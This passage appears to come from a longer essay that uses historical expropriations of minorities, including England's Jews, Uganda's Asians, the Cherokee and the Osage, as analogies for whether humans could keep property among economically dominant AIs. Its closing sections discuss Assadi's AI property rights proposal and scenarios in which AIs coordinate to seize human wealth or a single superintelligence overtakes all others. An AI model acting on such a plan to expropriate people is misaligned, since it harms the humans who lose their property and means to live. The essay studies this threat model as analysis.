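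Henry reached this point in the 1240s. He was fighting expensive wars abroad, and Parliament had refused him new taxes since 1237. In 1241 his officials counted the Jewish population, sealed the chests and listed every bond. He demanded £13,333 from the lenders and, in 1244, before they had finished paying, another £40,000. If people didn't pay, sheriffs took them to the Tower of London. Koyama regards these taxes as expropriation.

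The taxes ruined many borrowers too. Some lenders had to call in loans they would normally have extended, and others sold their bonds cheaply to courtiers, who were much more ruthless about taking the land that secured the loans. Small landowners who lost their estates this way had a new grievance against both the court and the Jews. During the civil war of 1264–67, rebels massacred Jews in London, Worcester and Canterbury and destroyed chests of bonds.

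Henry also stopped Jews from leaving England. If they had been free to emigrate, he could have taxed them only up to the point where they preferred to go. In 1254 he refused to let a prominent London Jew named Elias leave. When Elias escaped with his own bonds, Henry prosecuted him for having "thievishly carried off Our proper chattels".

### Why expulsion followed

By the 1270s the lenders could no longer pay much. In 1275 Edward I agreed to ban Jewish lending, and Parliament gave him a tax on wool exports in return. Many Jews had no other way to earn a living and went on lending. Edward returned from Gascony in 1289 owing £110,000 to Italian bankers and needed another tax. Parliament wanted Jewish lending to end for good, but Edward was known for breaking his promises, and he could revive the Exchequer as long as Jews lived in England.

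On 18 July 1290 Edward I ordered all Jews to leave England by 1 November, with only what they could carry. He took their houses and about £20,000 in unpaid debts, most of which he never collected. Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received. The lenders' remaining wealth was therefore a small part of what he gained. Owners with little left to take can still be in danger if somebody else will pay to have them removed.

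No record gives the exact terms of this bargain. Some historians emphasize religious hatred, or Edward's turn to religion after an illness in 1287. Koyama replies that hatred doesn't explain why the Crown had stopped Jews from leaving. This is a good answer for the 1250s, when Jews were still valuable to the king, but a weaker one for 1290, when they had become much poorer. Both explanations may be partly right, since Parliament might not have paid for the expulsion of a group its members didn't hate.

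France acted more suddenly. On the morning of 22 July 1306, soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in the country on the king's orders (Johnson and Koyama, 2019, *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking*). Nine years later, the Crown let Jews return on condition that they lend money and serve as its fiscal agents (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*).

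### Muslim traders in Indian ports

Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. Many lived as small minorities in ports under Hindu rulers. A Muslim cleric wrote in 1528 that the local rulers on the Malabar coast respected Muslims' customs and avoided harming them, even though Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, asks why these traders were safer than many other commercial minorities.

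One model describes a town of locals and outsiders, where everyone can work, leave or attack someone else. A local who robs a competitor gets the competitor's goods and may also scare other competitors away. If the outsiders sell something that locals need and can't produce, driving them away makes it scarce and expensive. But this protects the outsiders only if locals can't take over the business. Locals can seize land, machines or money, and they can learn a simple craft.

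Nobody could seize the Muslim traders' main advantage. Pilgrims to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, which was closed to Hindus, and the pilgrim routes gave Muslims contacts throughout the region. In overland trade, however, merchants could split a long road into short stages, and Hindus could take over each one.

Jha adds that the majority must share in the profits, or a crisis may tempt them to take everything at once. In the ports, any Muslim could enter the trade by following the pilgrim routes, even a recent convert with no family connections. Competition among Muslims therefore kept prices reasonable for their Hindu customers. Traders also paid taxes and gave money for public projects, including water supplies and Hindu temples.

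To test whether this had a lasting effect, Jha compared 59 former medieval ports with other Indian towns. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the ports had at least one riot between Hindus and Muslims, compared with 42% of the other towns and 17% of the other towns that had a natural harbour. After he allowed for geography and political history, former ports were still about 25 percentage points less likely to have had a riot, and they had about a fifth as many riots. Between 1950 and 1995, they had about half as many as similar towns.

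To check whether traders had simply settled in peaceful places, Jha used inlets in the medieval coastline, which sheltered ships from storms but had no obvious connection with local tolerance. His estimates from these harbours also suggest that trade reduced violence, though they are much less precise. Continuing trade doesn't seem to explain the result either. Thirteen of the ports had silted up by 1901 and were about as peaceful as the rest. Towns that served as overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns once he accounted for their past.

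Surat and Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles apart, illustrate the difference. Surat was a pilgrimage port and has long had a reputation for good relations between Hindus and Muslims. Ahmadabad was a Muslim capital, where craftsmen of both religions competed for the same rich patrons. About one person in eight is Muslim in each city. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting that killed more than 324 people.

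These figures measure only riots, and residents of a town without riots could still have taken traders' property in other ways. More than half of the former ports also had at least one riot by 1995. The traders' neighbours couldn't seize their network, but a foreign navy could disrupt it. After the Portuguese reached India in 1498, they destroyed the trade of several ports, often by blockade.

### Uganda's Asians

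Uganda's Asians, most of whose families had come from India during British rule, also had skills and connections that others couldn't easily replace. In 1972 they numbered about 80,000, less than 1% of the population, but they owned most of the larger shops, cotton gins, factories and sugar estates, and by one estimate received about a fifth of national income. Jha contrasts South Asians in East Africa with the Muslim traders, because outsiders found it harder to enter the South Asians' trade.

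In August 1972 Idi Amin, a general who had seized power the year before, gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave the country. He said they were sabotaging the economy. The order targeted those without Ugandan citizenship, but officials rejected the papers of thousands who believed they were citizens. Families could take about £50 and limited luggage, and soldiers robbed many of them on the way to the airport. About 28,000 people went to Britain, and others went to Canada, India and elsewhere.

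The government gave away more than 5,600 firms, farms and estates, nearly all of them to individuals, including many soldiers and other supporters of Amin. Some of the new owners sold the stock in their shops and didn't know how to replace it. National output fell by about 5% between 1972 and 1975, and manufacturing output fell by about two thirds between 1972 and 1979. Sugar production, which two Asian families had dominated, had almost stopped by the mid-1980s. Much of this damage came from Amin's misrule and the war that overthrew him in 1979, rather than from the expulsion.

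Uganda's Asians were useful to the country, but this didn't protect them, because Amin himself lost little by expelling them. The expulsion was popular, and he could use their property to reward the army that kept him in power. Customers, employees and farmers bore most of the loss. A group's usefulness protects it only if the people who could order a seizure would suffer from it themselves.

A 1982 law allowed former owners to reclaim their property, but most had to wait until the early 1990s, when President Yoweri Museveni's government wanted foreign investment and loans. It then returned several thousand properties, often in bad condition. The two sugar families had returned earlier and rebuilt their estates. As in medieval France, the state invited the owners back because it needed what they could do.

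Even full restitution would have left a large loss. At a 5% annual return, getting a building back after 20 years is worth only 38% as much as never losing it. In a fast-growing economy, the building would also be a much smaller share of total wealth by then, unless its value had risen too.

### How often persecution came

Anderson and colleagues recorded 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800, including 821 expulsions and 545 pogroms (mob attacks). A city with a Jewish community had about a 2.2% chance of a persecution in any five-year period, or about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 36% of communities would suffer at least one within a century. The rate for expulsions alone was a little under 0.3% a year, at which about one in four communities would be expelled within a century.

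These rates only roughly measure the danger of expropriation, because some victims of pogroms kept their property and ruinous taxes such as Henry's don't count as persecutions in the data. Over 25 years, a rate of 0.45% a year adds up to about 11%, some twenty times the risk per generation that Caplan assumed for humans among ems.

The rates varied widely between countries. The rates in the table are calculated from the study's counts of persecutions and of the years each city had a Jewish community.

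| Country | Persecutions per city per year before 1600 | Chance of at least one in a century at that rate | Persecutions per city per year after 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1.56% | 79% | none |
| France | 0.92% | 60% | 0.09% |
| Germany | 0.82% | 56% | 0.12% |
| Spain | 0.57% | 43% | no openly Jewish communities left |
| Italy | 0.36% | 30% | 0.22% |
| Poland | 0.29% | 25% | 0.30% |

A national expulsion counts once for every city it reached, which helps explain why England's rate is so high. National expulsions also meant that the risks in different cities were not independent. A family with relatives and loans in ten English towns was well protected against a riot in one of them, but not against Edward I's expulsion order, which covered the whole country.

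Anderson and colleagues also found that persecution was more likely after a run of cold summers, which could ruin harvests and cause unrest in medieval Europe. When the growing season had averaged about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual over five years, the chance of a persecution in the next five rose from 2.2% to 3.2%. The increase is half as large without the expulsions from Spain and Portugal in the 1490s, and estimates from yearly data are weaker and less certain.

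Cold weather was about twice as dangerous for Jews in places with weak states. In 1320, after several terrible harvests, a popular movement called the Shepherds' Crusade massacred Jews in towns across southern France. The king had recently let Jews back in and tried to protect them, but he couldn't where his authority was weak. After 1600 the link between cold weather and persecution disappeared. Hatred of Jews remained widespread, but stronger governments were better at keeping order and depended less on emergency seizures. Legal limits on rulers and legal protection for capital made no clear difference in this period, and mattered less than a ruler's ability to protect a minority when he wanted to.

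Most pogroms in the Russian Empire came in three short waves. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, recorded pogroms from 1800 to 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region where the empire allowed Jews to live. They divided the region into squares half a degree wide. Averaged over the whole period, the chance of a pogrom in a square was 0.5% a year, close to the earlier European rate.

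Each wave of pogroms came when a bad harvest coincided with a political crisis, such as the assassination of a tsar, a lost war or a revolution. During such crises, a local crop failure raised the chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8 points. Economic shocks had no such effect in calmer times, and even the great famine of 1891 didn't set off a wave.

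The violence also depended on what local Jews did for a living. In a year with a political crisis, a local crop failure and high grain prices, the chance of a pogrom was 12.5% where all moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish, and about zero where no lenders and few grain traders were. Grosfeld and colleagues think lenders normally let peasants delay repayment after a bad harvest because both sides expected to do business again. In their account, nobody could count on that in a political crisis, so lenders demanded their money at once and some debtors attacked them. The cause is hard to prove because no natural experiment determined where Jews became lenders, but the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for earlier anti-Jewish violence.

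A constant yearly rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a given year. A district could go decades without a pogrom and then face 25 times the average risk when several things went wrong at once. Its lenders would have learned very little from fifty quiet years about how their neighbours would behave in the next crisis.

### Owners with nothing to sell

Being useful protected minorities in some of the worst crises. Grosfeld and colleagues cite research on the attacks that followed the Black Death, which found that towns spared their Jews where Jews provided loans and trade. They also cite research on Germany after the Reformation, when Protestants dropped the ban on lending at interest and began to compete with Jewish lenders. It found that anti-Jewish violence rose in Protestant areas but not in Catholic ones. Jews in Protestant areas could still lend, but their neighbours no longer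 needed them for loans.

Full automation would put all humans in a similar position. In the earlier example, the ruler spared the lender because the business earned $20 a year when the lender ran it and only $5 when anyone else did. A rentier's shares, however, earn $5 a year whoever owns them. If the ruler taxes half of that, he gets $2.50 a year, which is worth $25 to him at a discount rate of 10%. If he seizes the shares, he gets the full $5 a year, which is worth $50. He therefore gains from seizing them even if he is patient and at peace.

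More generally, suppose property earns *a* in its owner's hands and *b* in anyone else's, and the ruler takes a fraction *τ* of the owner's income in tax. If seizing the property costs him nothing, a patient ruler leaves it alone only if

*τa > b*

For a rentier, *a* equals *b*, so even a tax of 100% would only make the ruler indifferent between taxing the property and seizing it. If AIs could manage the property better than its human owners, *b* would be larger than *a*, and output would rise after a seizure, whereas in Uganda it fell.

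Under Jha's model, too, human owners would have little reason to feel secure, because they would live on land, machines and financial wealth, which others can take and use. The Muslim traders could also move to another port and take their contacts with them, but humans would have nowhere to move if AIs ran the whole world economy.

But the formula leaves out what the takers would lose by seizing the property. Retired people in rich countries are safe even though many produce nothing, because they vote, have working children and hold their property under the same laws as everyone else. England's Jews had none of these protections, and Uganda's Asians had too few. If humans were no longer useful, AIs would need some other reason to leave human property alone, such as relying on the same legal system.

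The Indian ports give some hope that a minority can stay safe after it stops being economically useful. Muslims had lost their hold on overseas trade by the early eighteenth century, yet the former ports were still unusually peaceful in the twentieth. Jha credits customs and organizations developed while Hindus and Muslims needed each other. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community long established in Surat, still tend to avoid trades that compete with their Hindu neighbours', and they pay for clinics that treat people of every religion. But they are still useful to those neighbours, so their safety doesn't show what would happen to a group with nothing to offer.

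If such customs take generations to grow, humans would have to start building them while AIs still depend on human workers, customers and courts. Humans would also have to choose their institutions carefully. England's register of loans, for example, made lending safer for half a century, but Henry III then used it to work out how much he could take from the lenders.

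## Native American land under treaty and trust

People who doubt that humans could keep property among much stronger AIs often cite the history of Native American land. Native Americans owned a continent when a society with better weapons, and eventually far more people and wealth, began to settle it. American officials kept careful records of Native American property, and the government acquired most of it by treaty and purchase. Today the federal government holds about 56 million acres in trust for Native Americans, roughly 3% of the area of the contiguous United States.

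### Buying land for less than a war would cost

In 1783 George Washington told Congress that it could buy Indian land for less than it would cost to fight for it. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) that this calculation explains most of what the United States did next. Wars against the tribes brought heavy losses. In King Philip's War of the 1670s, the tribes damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its men died. Later, the United States fought only three battles to win what is now the Midwest, and lost two of them badly.

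The government also kept down the price it paid for tribal land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could buy land from tribes, so settlers and speculators couldn't bid against it. Federal negotiators also used threats and bribed chiefs. The government usually paid less than two cents an acre east of the Mississippi and charged settlers about two dollars.

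Each purchase made the next one cheaper, because settlers moved onto the new land, spread diseases and killed or drove away the game. This made the neighbouring land less valuable to the people who hunted there. Kades describes the government repeating these steps across the continent. Fearon analysed this kind of situation, in which the weaker side keeps giving way because no single concession is worth a war.

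From 1790 to 1840, the US government signed far more treaties with tribes than it fought battles against them, but over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports an explanation by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney. In the earlier period, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had a reason to seek a peaceful solution. After the Mexican War of the 1840s, the United States had a standing army funded by taxpayers across the country.

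Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) estimated that the government paid Native nations about $2.6 billion for the Louisiana Territory between 1804 and 2012, including later legal settlements. That is about $5 an acre for 530 million acres, far below what the land was worth, and some of the money came a century late. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The award was the land's 1877 value, $17.1 million, plus 5% simple interest. With compound interest at the same rate, it would have been about $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money and still want the land.

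### The Cherokee removal

By 1783 the Cherokees had given up more than half of their original territory in the Southeast. Two years later, the Treaty of Hopewell set a border between them and the United States and placed American settlers on the Cherokee side under Cherokee law. American officials then urged the Cherokees to give up hunting and live like white farmers. Many did, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*. They founded courts and a republican government, and they published laws and newspapers in a script that the Cherokee Sequoyah had invented.

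The Cherokee economy did well. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found that most Cherokee households produced more food than they needed. Crepelle (2025) writes that the Cherokee literacy rate was three times that of their white neighbours. In the 1820s the Cherokee council told the United States that it would sell no more land, and made it a capital crime for any Cherokee to do so. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution in 1827.

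But in 1802 the federal government had promised Georgia that it would acquire all Indian land in the state. Between 1827 and 1831, Georgia's legislature extended its own laws over Cherokee territory, declared the Cherokee government abolished and began preparing a lottery to give the land to white Georgians. The historian Claudio Saunt says in an interview (Lee and Saunt) that during the winter of 1826–27 three southern senators had planned this use of state law to force tribes out. Miners also poured into Cherokee territory after prospectors reported gold in 1828. In 1830 Congress authorized President Andrew Jackson to negotiate treaties to move eastern tribes west of the Mississippi.

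The Cherokees went to court, but in 1831 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over their case. The next year it decided in favour of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. It held that Georgia had no right to impose its laws on Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Jackson did nothing to enforce it. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* reports that he described it to a general as "still born". Worcester was not released until January 1833, after he accepted a pardon.

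In 1835 a minority faction of Cherokees signed a removal treaty without their government's permission. The treaty exchanged the nation's land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The US Senate approved it by a single vote, and a protest with 16,000 Cherokee signatures didn't change the outcome.

The army began rounding up the Cherokees in May 1838. About 2,000 died of disease in detention camps that summer, and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the journey or soon after, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who travelled with them, estimated that more than 4,000 died, nearly a fifth of the nation. In *The price of Cherokee removal*, Gregg and Wishart (2012) think the true number was considerably lower, and their conclusion implies fewer than 3,000.

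Officials in Washington tried to save money even on medicine for the people they were moving. Saunt's *How a Commissary General and His Clerks Dispossessed Thousands* describes an officer who sought reimbursement for $35 he had spent to keep sick people from dying on the road, and a clerk who rejected the claim as irregular.

### Who paid for removal and who gained

The Cherokees received about 63 cents an acre for 7.9 million acres, when the government's minimum price for its own land was $1.25. Gregg and Wishart estimate the total social cost of their removal at $9.24 million in 1838 dollars. American taxpayers bore about 44% of this. The largest cost to the Cherokees was the unpaid part of their land's value, followed by lost harvests. Relative to a year's output, removal cost them more than any major war has cost the American population.

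Removal as a whole cost far more than its supporters had expected. The government moved about 80,000 people across the Mississippi. It had budgeted $500,000 and spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of Saunt's book. In Florida, a war to remove a few thousand Seminoles lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers, mostly through disease. Removal took up a fifth of the federal budget in 1837 and 1838, according to an exhibition text that the history site Bunk republished.

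Yet the same text calls removal a spectacular success at creating wealth. Planters turned much of the land into cotton plantations worked by slaves, and Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per person than any other states. Northern bankers and European investors lent money and bought shares in companies that speculated in Native land. As in Uganda, the people who most wanted the seizure bore little of its cost. Taxpayers across the country paid for the soldiers and transport, while Georgia gave Cherokee farms to lottery winners for almost nothing.

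### Allotment

The treaty of 1835 promised the Cherokees that no state would ever include their new land without their consent. In 1898 Congress began to break up their common property, and in 1907 the land became part of the new state of Oklahoma. By 1907 the government had been dividing other reservations for two decades.

Tribes held most reservations in common. The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act after the senator who sponsored it, allowed the president to have a reservation surveyed and to assign 160 acres to each head of a family, 80 to each single adult and 40 to each child. Reformers supported the act because they thought private farms would make Native Americans prosperous, and settlers supported it because they wanted the leftover land. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and the state couldn't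 tax it. After that, it would become ordinary private property.

Suppose 400 families, each with two parents and three children, lived on a reservation of 500,000 acres. Each family would receive 280 acres, or 112,000 in total. Officials would call the remaining 388,000 acres "surplus". The government could buy this land from the tribe, open it to settlers and hold the payment in the Treasury for the tribe.

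At first, a tribe had to agree to the sale of its land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty without the tribe's consent. The government continued to pay for land although it no longer had to, and Kades notes that Congress began setting the price itself in 1904.

Many families then lost their own plots too. A 1906 law let officials end the trust period early for owners they considered competent. Some of these owners sold because they needed cash or buyers cheated them, and others lost their farms when they couldn't pay a mortgage or the new property tax. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 50 million in 1934, when Congress stopped allotment. Surplus land accounted for about 60 million acres of the loss. Most of the rest came from individual owners, who lost about two thirds of the land they had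 received to outsiders.

This was a loss of 2.1% a year, only slightly faster than the decline of British peers' wealth relative to average incomes. Almost all of the land was lost without fighting, through statutes, sales, mortgages and tax bills. In 1887 Native Americans held about 7% of the land in the contiguous United States but made up less than half a per cent of the population. Many voters therefore wanted the land, and few would vote to protect Native ownership of it.

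Allotment suggests a risk in protecting people by giving each of them property. Poor families that are allowed to sell their land sometimes have to, and buyers can deal with them one at a time. Growiec and colleagues propose making citizens' shares in the machine economy non-transferable, which would guard against this. But under common ownership, a few people can sign everything away at once, as the Cherokee faction did.

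### The Osage

The Osage kept their most valuable property, the minerals under their land, in common and still own it. In the 1870s they bought a reservation of nearly 1.5 million acres in what is now Oklahoma, using money from the sale of their land in Kansas. The Dawes Act did not apply to them, so they could bargain when Congress decided to divide their reservation in 1906. They divided all the land among the tribe's 2,229 enrolled members, about 660 acres each, which left no surplus for settlers. The tribe kept the minerals, and each member received an equal share of the income from them, called a headright, which could be inherited but not sold.

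The reservation turned out to hold enormous oil deposits. In 1923 the tribe took in more than $30 million, or over $13,000 per headright, when many American workers earned less than $1,500 a year.

Congress then restricted how the Osage could use their money. Under a 1921 law, adults with at least half Indian ancestry could generally receive no more than $1,000 every three months unless officials had declared them competent. Local courts appointed guardians, mostly white businessmen and lawyers, to manage the rest. Some guardians bought goods and sold them to the people in their care at inflated prices, and others stole the money outright. One government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million by 1925.

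Outsiders could also inherit headrights. William Hale, a rancher whose nephew had married an Osage woman named Mollie Kyle, arranged the murders of several of her relatives so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to his nephew. At least two dozen Osage were murdered or died in suspicious circumstances in the early 1920s, and the true number was probably much higher. Local officials investigated few of these deaths properly. Federal agents built a case against Hale, and a jury convicted him in 1929. In 1925 Congress had barred people who weren't Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone with at least half Osage ancestry.

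Congress originally reserved the minerals to the Osage for only 25 years, but it extended the period several times and made the arrangement permanent in 1978. In 2023 a federal judge ordered the owners of a wind farm to remove their turbines because the owners had dug up rock for the foundations without a mining lease from the tribe. Outsiders now own about a quarter of the headrights and most of the surface land.

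A rule against selling therefore kept the Osage as legal owners of the asset throughout the 1920s, but it couldn't protect their income. Other people decided how much of their own money the Osage could spend.

### Money in trust

The government also managed money for Native Americans, and did so badly from early on. In 1860 a government clerk, Godard Bailey, stole bonds from a fund that held $3 million for seventeen tribes, most of it payment for land they had been forced to leave. *The Case of the Abstracted Indian Bonds* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2022) reports that the law already required officials to invest such money in federal bonds. Officials had nevertheless kept buying southern bonds shortly before the Civil War. A committee of Congress concluded that the tribes deserved compensation for the theft. The historian Emilie Connolly shows that the government also invested tribes'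 money in state bonds that paid for banks and canals. These helped settlers move further west, so the tribes were lending money for the expansion that threatened their remaining land.

After allotment, officials collected rent and royalties on millions of acres of individual plots and were supposed to pay the owners. When an owner died, the heirs inherited the plot jointly. If each owner had three heirs, a plot would have 81 owners after four generations, each entitled to a little over 1% of the rent. Some plots ended up with hundreds of owners, and records were missing or wrong.

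Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued the government in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders. Officials could not work out how much the accounts should have contained. Her lawyers asked for $47 billion. In 2008 a judge awarded $456 million, but an appeals court overturned the award. The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the money a year later. About $1.5 billion went to account holders, and $1.9 billion was for buying small shares of plots from willing owners and returning them to tribes.

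The lawsuit took more than a decade even though the government admitted that the money belonged to the account holders. If AIs managed humans' savings, the humans might similarly win in court and still be unable to prove how much they had lost.

### Whether taking the land paid

Yudkowsky uses this history to argue against people who expect comparative advantage to keep humans safe. He writes that the principle doesn't imply that Europeans could become richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

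The record mostly supports him. A government that could buy land for two cents and sell it for two dollars had little reason to leave it in Native hands. Productive owners were no safer than others. The Cherokees grew surplus food and traded with their neighbours, but planters thought they could earn more from the same fields with enslaved workers. Kades suggests the French got on better with Native Americans than the British did because the French came for furs and needed skilled trappers, whereas British farmers wanted the land.

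Yudkowsky's comparison of trade with seizure omits the government's most common method, which was buying land under threat. Native Americans were paid, and sometimes delayed the loss of their land for generations, because they could do damage if the government fought them. Their bargaining power declined as that ability did. Humans would have little such bargaining power if AIs could overcome their resistance as easily as Yudkowsky expects.

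Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that taking all the land was in the conquerors' interest. He describes Andrew Jackson's removal policy as a break with that of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up most of it without harm. In Assadi's view, Jackson broke treaties out of racism and because the government had too few police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

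He is right that removal was costly, as the $75 million and the Seminole war show, but he overstates Jackson's break with Jefferson. Jackson used more force, though both presidents wanted the land. The New Georgia Encyclopedia reports that Jefferson had long considered moving the eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi and tried to persuade the Cherokees to go. The federal promise to Georgia also dates from Jefferson's presidency. In an 1803 letter, he hoped that influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts so that they would sell land to pay them.

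The effect on later wars is harder to judge. Battles became more common after removal, but Anderson and McChesney's explanation, the standing army, fits the same dates. Whatever removal did to the government's reputation among tribes, it did not make white Americans fear for their own farms. Georgia's lottery applied only to Cherokee land, so everyone could see who was a target. Hanson's reader worried about the same situation when he imagined robots coordinating against humans.

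Assadi also notes that conquerors have usually left much property in place. Many Indian princes kept their estates under the British, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors took all the property of the peoples they defeated. He thinks expropriation tends to be more complete when one side is far more advanced. Another explanation is that these conquerors lived off the taxes and labour of the people they ruled, so they needed those people to keep producing. American settlers brought their own families and slaves, so they had less need of Native American labour. Humans who no longer worked would be in the Native Americans' position, because the economy wouldn't depend on their labour.

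Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total and rational expropriation. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and he writes that its people had lost much of their technology and had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with. Colonists killed many of them in a short war and sent the survivors to a settlement where they gradually died out.

The British arrived in Tasmania in 1803, signed no treaty, paid nothing and within about thirty years had taken the whole island, much of it for sheep. But they had to fight for it, in a war in the 1820s and early 1830s that killed more than 200 colonists and at least 600 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men across the island in a line to drive the remaining fighters into a corner, but they captured only two.

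After this failed, George Augustus Robinson, a builder working for the governor, travelled around the island with Aboriginal guides, negotiated with the survivors and persuaded most of them to move to Flinders Island. In 1846 eight men there petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement, and that the government had not kept its promises. Most of the people on Flinders Island died of disease, but about 30,000 people in Tasmania now identify as Aboriginal, many of them descended from women who had lived with seal hunters on smaller islands.

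Assadi concludes from such cases that AIs would be more likely to expropriate humans if a separate and very powerful AI society appeared suddenly than if many different AIs gradually joined human organizations. Tasmania fits this view, but the Cherokees are a difficult case for it. They had dealt with British colonists and Americans for more than a century and had adopted much of their farming, law and government. Assadi could reply that the Cherokees remained a separate nation by choice and never became equal members of Georgia's legal system. Georgia barred them from testifying against white people in its courts while it was preparing to give away their land.

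## The proposal to give AIs property rights

Humans' property might be safe among AIs that lived under the same property law, even if humans had no army and nothing to sell. Assadi wants to bring this about by letting AIs own property. An AI with savings would be harmed by the collapse of the legal system that protects them, unlike an AI that can own nothing. Hanson had already advised people to rely on shared law more than on shared values. Assadi tries to explain why AIs would keep following such a law after humans had become useless to them.

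He described the plan to the podcaster Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. It would cover AIs whose goals stay much the same from one situation to another, and he thought the models of early 2026 did not qualify. They could refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts, and own land, shares and bonds. Nobody would own the AIs themselves, but humans could keep everything else they have, including AI companies and data centres. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that wants to automate jobs, so he has an interest in the matter too.

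### Why a seizure would frighten other owners

In Assadi's account, property is a focal point, meaning that people respect each other's claims because each expects the others to do the same. AIs that had grown rich under this arrangement would need it to trade, invest and hire one another. If some of them took everything humans own, the rest would have to wonder whether they were next. They would work and invest less, since they might not keep the proceeds, and even the AIs that took the property would find less to buy. He thinks this would restrain even an AI that wanted only paperclips, because it could earn money and buy them.

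Assadi's main example is Alaska. Everything there, apart from federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and Alaska couldn't win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of fellow feeling, but mainly because an economic disaster would follow if nobody trusted American property rights any more. Seizing Alaska's property would also bring each other American only about $3,000. American households own around $185 trillion, so a fall of little more than half a per cent in the value of their property would cancel the gain.

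Filan doubted that the comparison with Alaskans holds. They do useful work, own guns and are much like other Americans, who can easily imagine being in their place, whereas a brilliant AI might not identify with a retired human.

Assadi's other example is War Communism, which the Bolsheviks adopted in Russia in 1918. They nationalized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants, suppressed private trade and planned to abolish money. According to the figures he gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin had expected the policy to succeed within six months, but he gave it up in 1921.

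Russia was also fighting a civil war, which caused some of this damage. More importantly, the Bolsheviks attacked almost all private property at once. The collapse shows what can happen to a country without secure property rights, but seizing one group's property may do far less harm to the economy. When Georgia gave away Cherokee farms, white farmers had no reason to fear for their own.

### Where the takers could draw a line

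AIs could safely rob humans if they could agree on a new rule that protected AIs but not humans. Assadi considers three such rules, which he calls rival focal points.

Assadi concedes that his argument would fail if an intelligence explosion let a single superintelligent AI overtake everyone else within days, because that AI would need neither an economy nor anybody's trust. He uses a measure from Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, which counts how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the figure is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. He thinks the recent figure is about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but expects it to be lower when AIs have to improve themselves without new chips or outside data. He puts the chance of such an explosion at 5% to 10%.

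AIs could also reserve property for those with superhuman skill at making agreements. If they could bind themselves perfectly, they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace and could agree to divide up what humans own. Assadi replies that even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide their strength or can't commit their future selves. AIs couldn't solve this by showing each other their code, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one party could hide a back door in it. He also points out that Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on the beach, even though it has legal and technical methods he will never understand.

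The simplest rule would protect AIs because they are AIs. Assadi replies that most of the natural ways to divide the world never lead to war, and that dividing it between humans and AIs would be most tempting if AIs were slaves. In 1804, after Haiti's slave revolt, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. AIs with rights would instead have human business partners and AI rivals.

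The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects AIs to adopt this rule. If humans didn't lose their wealth fast enough, he writes, AIs would at some point coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but no power. England's Jews and Uganda's Asians are examples, and in both cases the people who took their property could easily tell them from everyone else.

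Assadi's best reply, in the interview with AXRP, is that AIs would also become obsolete. Weak AIs that do useful work today can expect better models to replace them, and will then have to live on their savings, just like humans. A rule that the useless may be robbed would therefore threaten them too. Assadi added that if engineers could keep upgrading old AIs so that they never had to retire, people might be able to upgrade humans as well, though Filan expected that to be harder. But even AIs that expect to retire could feel safe under a rule that protected every retired AI and no human, as with Hanson's retired ems, and Assadi's reply doesn't show why they would distrust such a rule.

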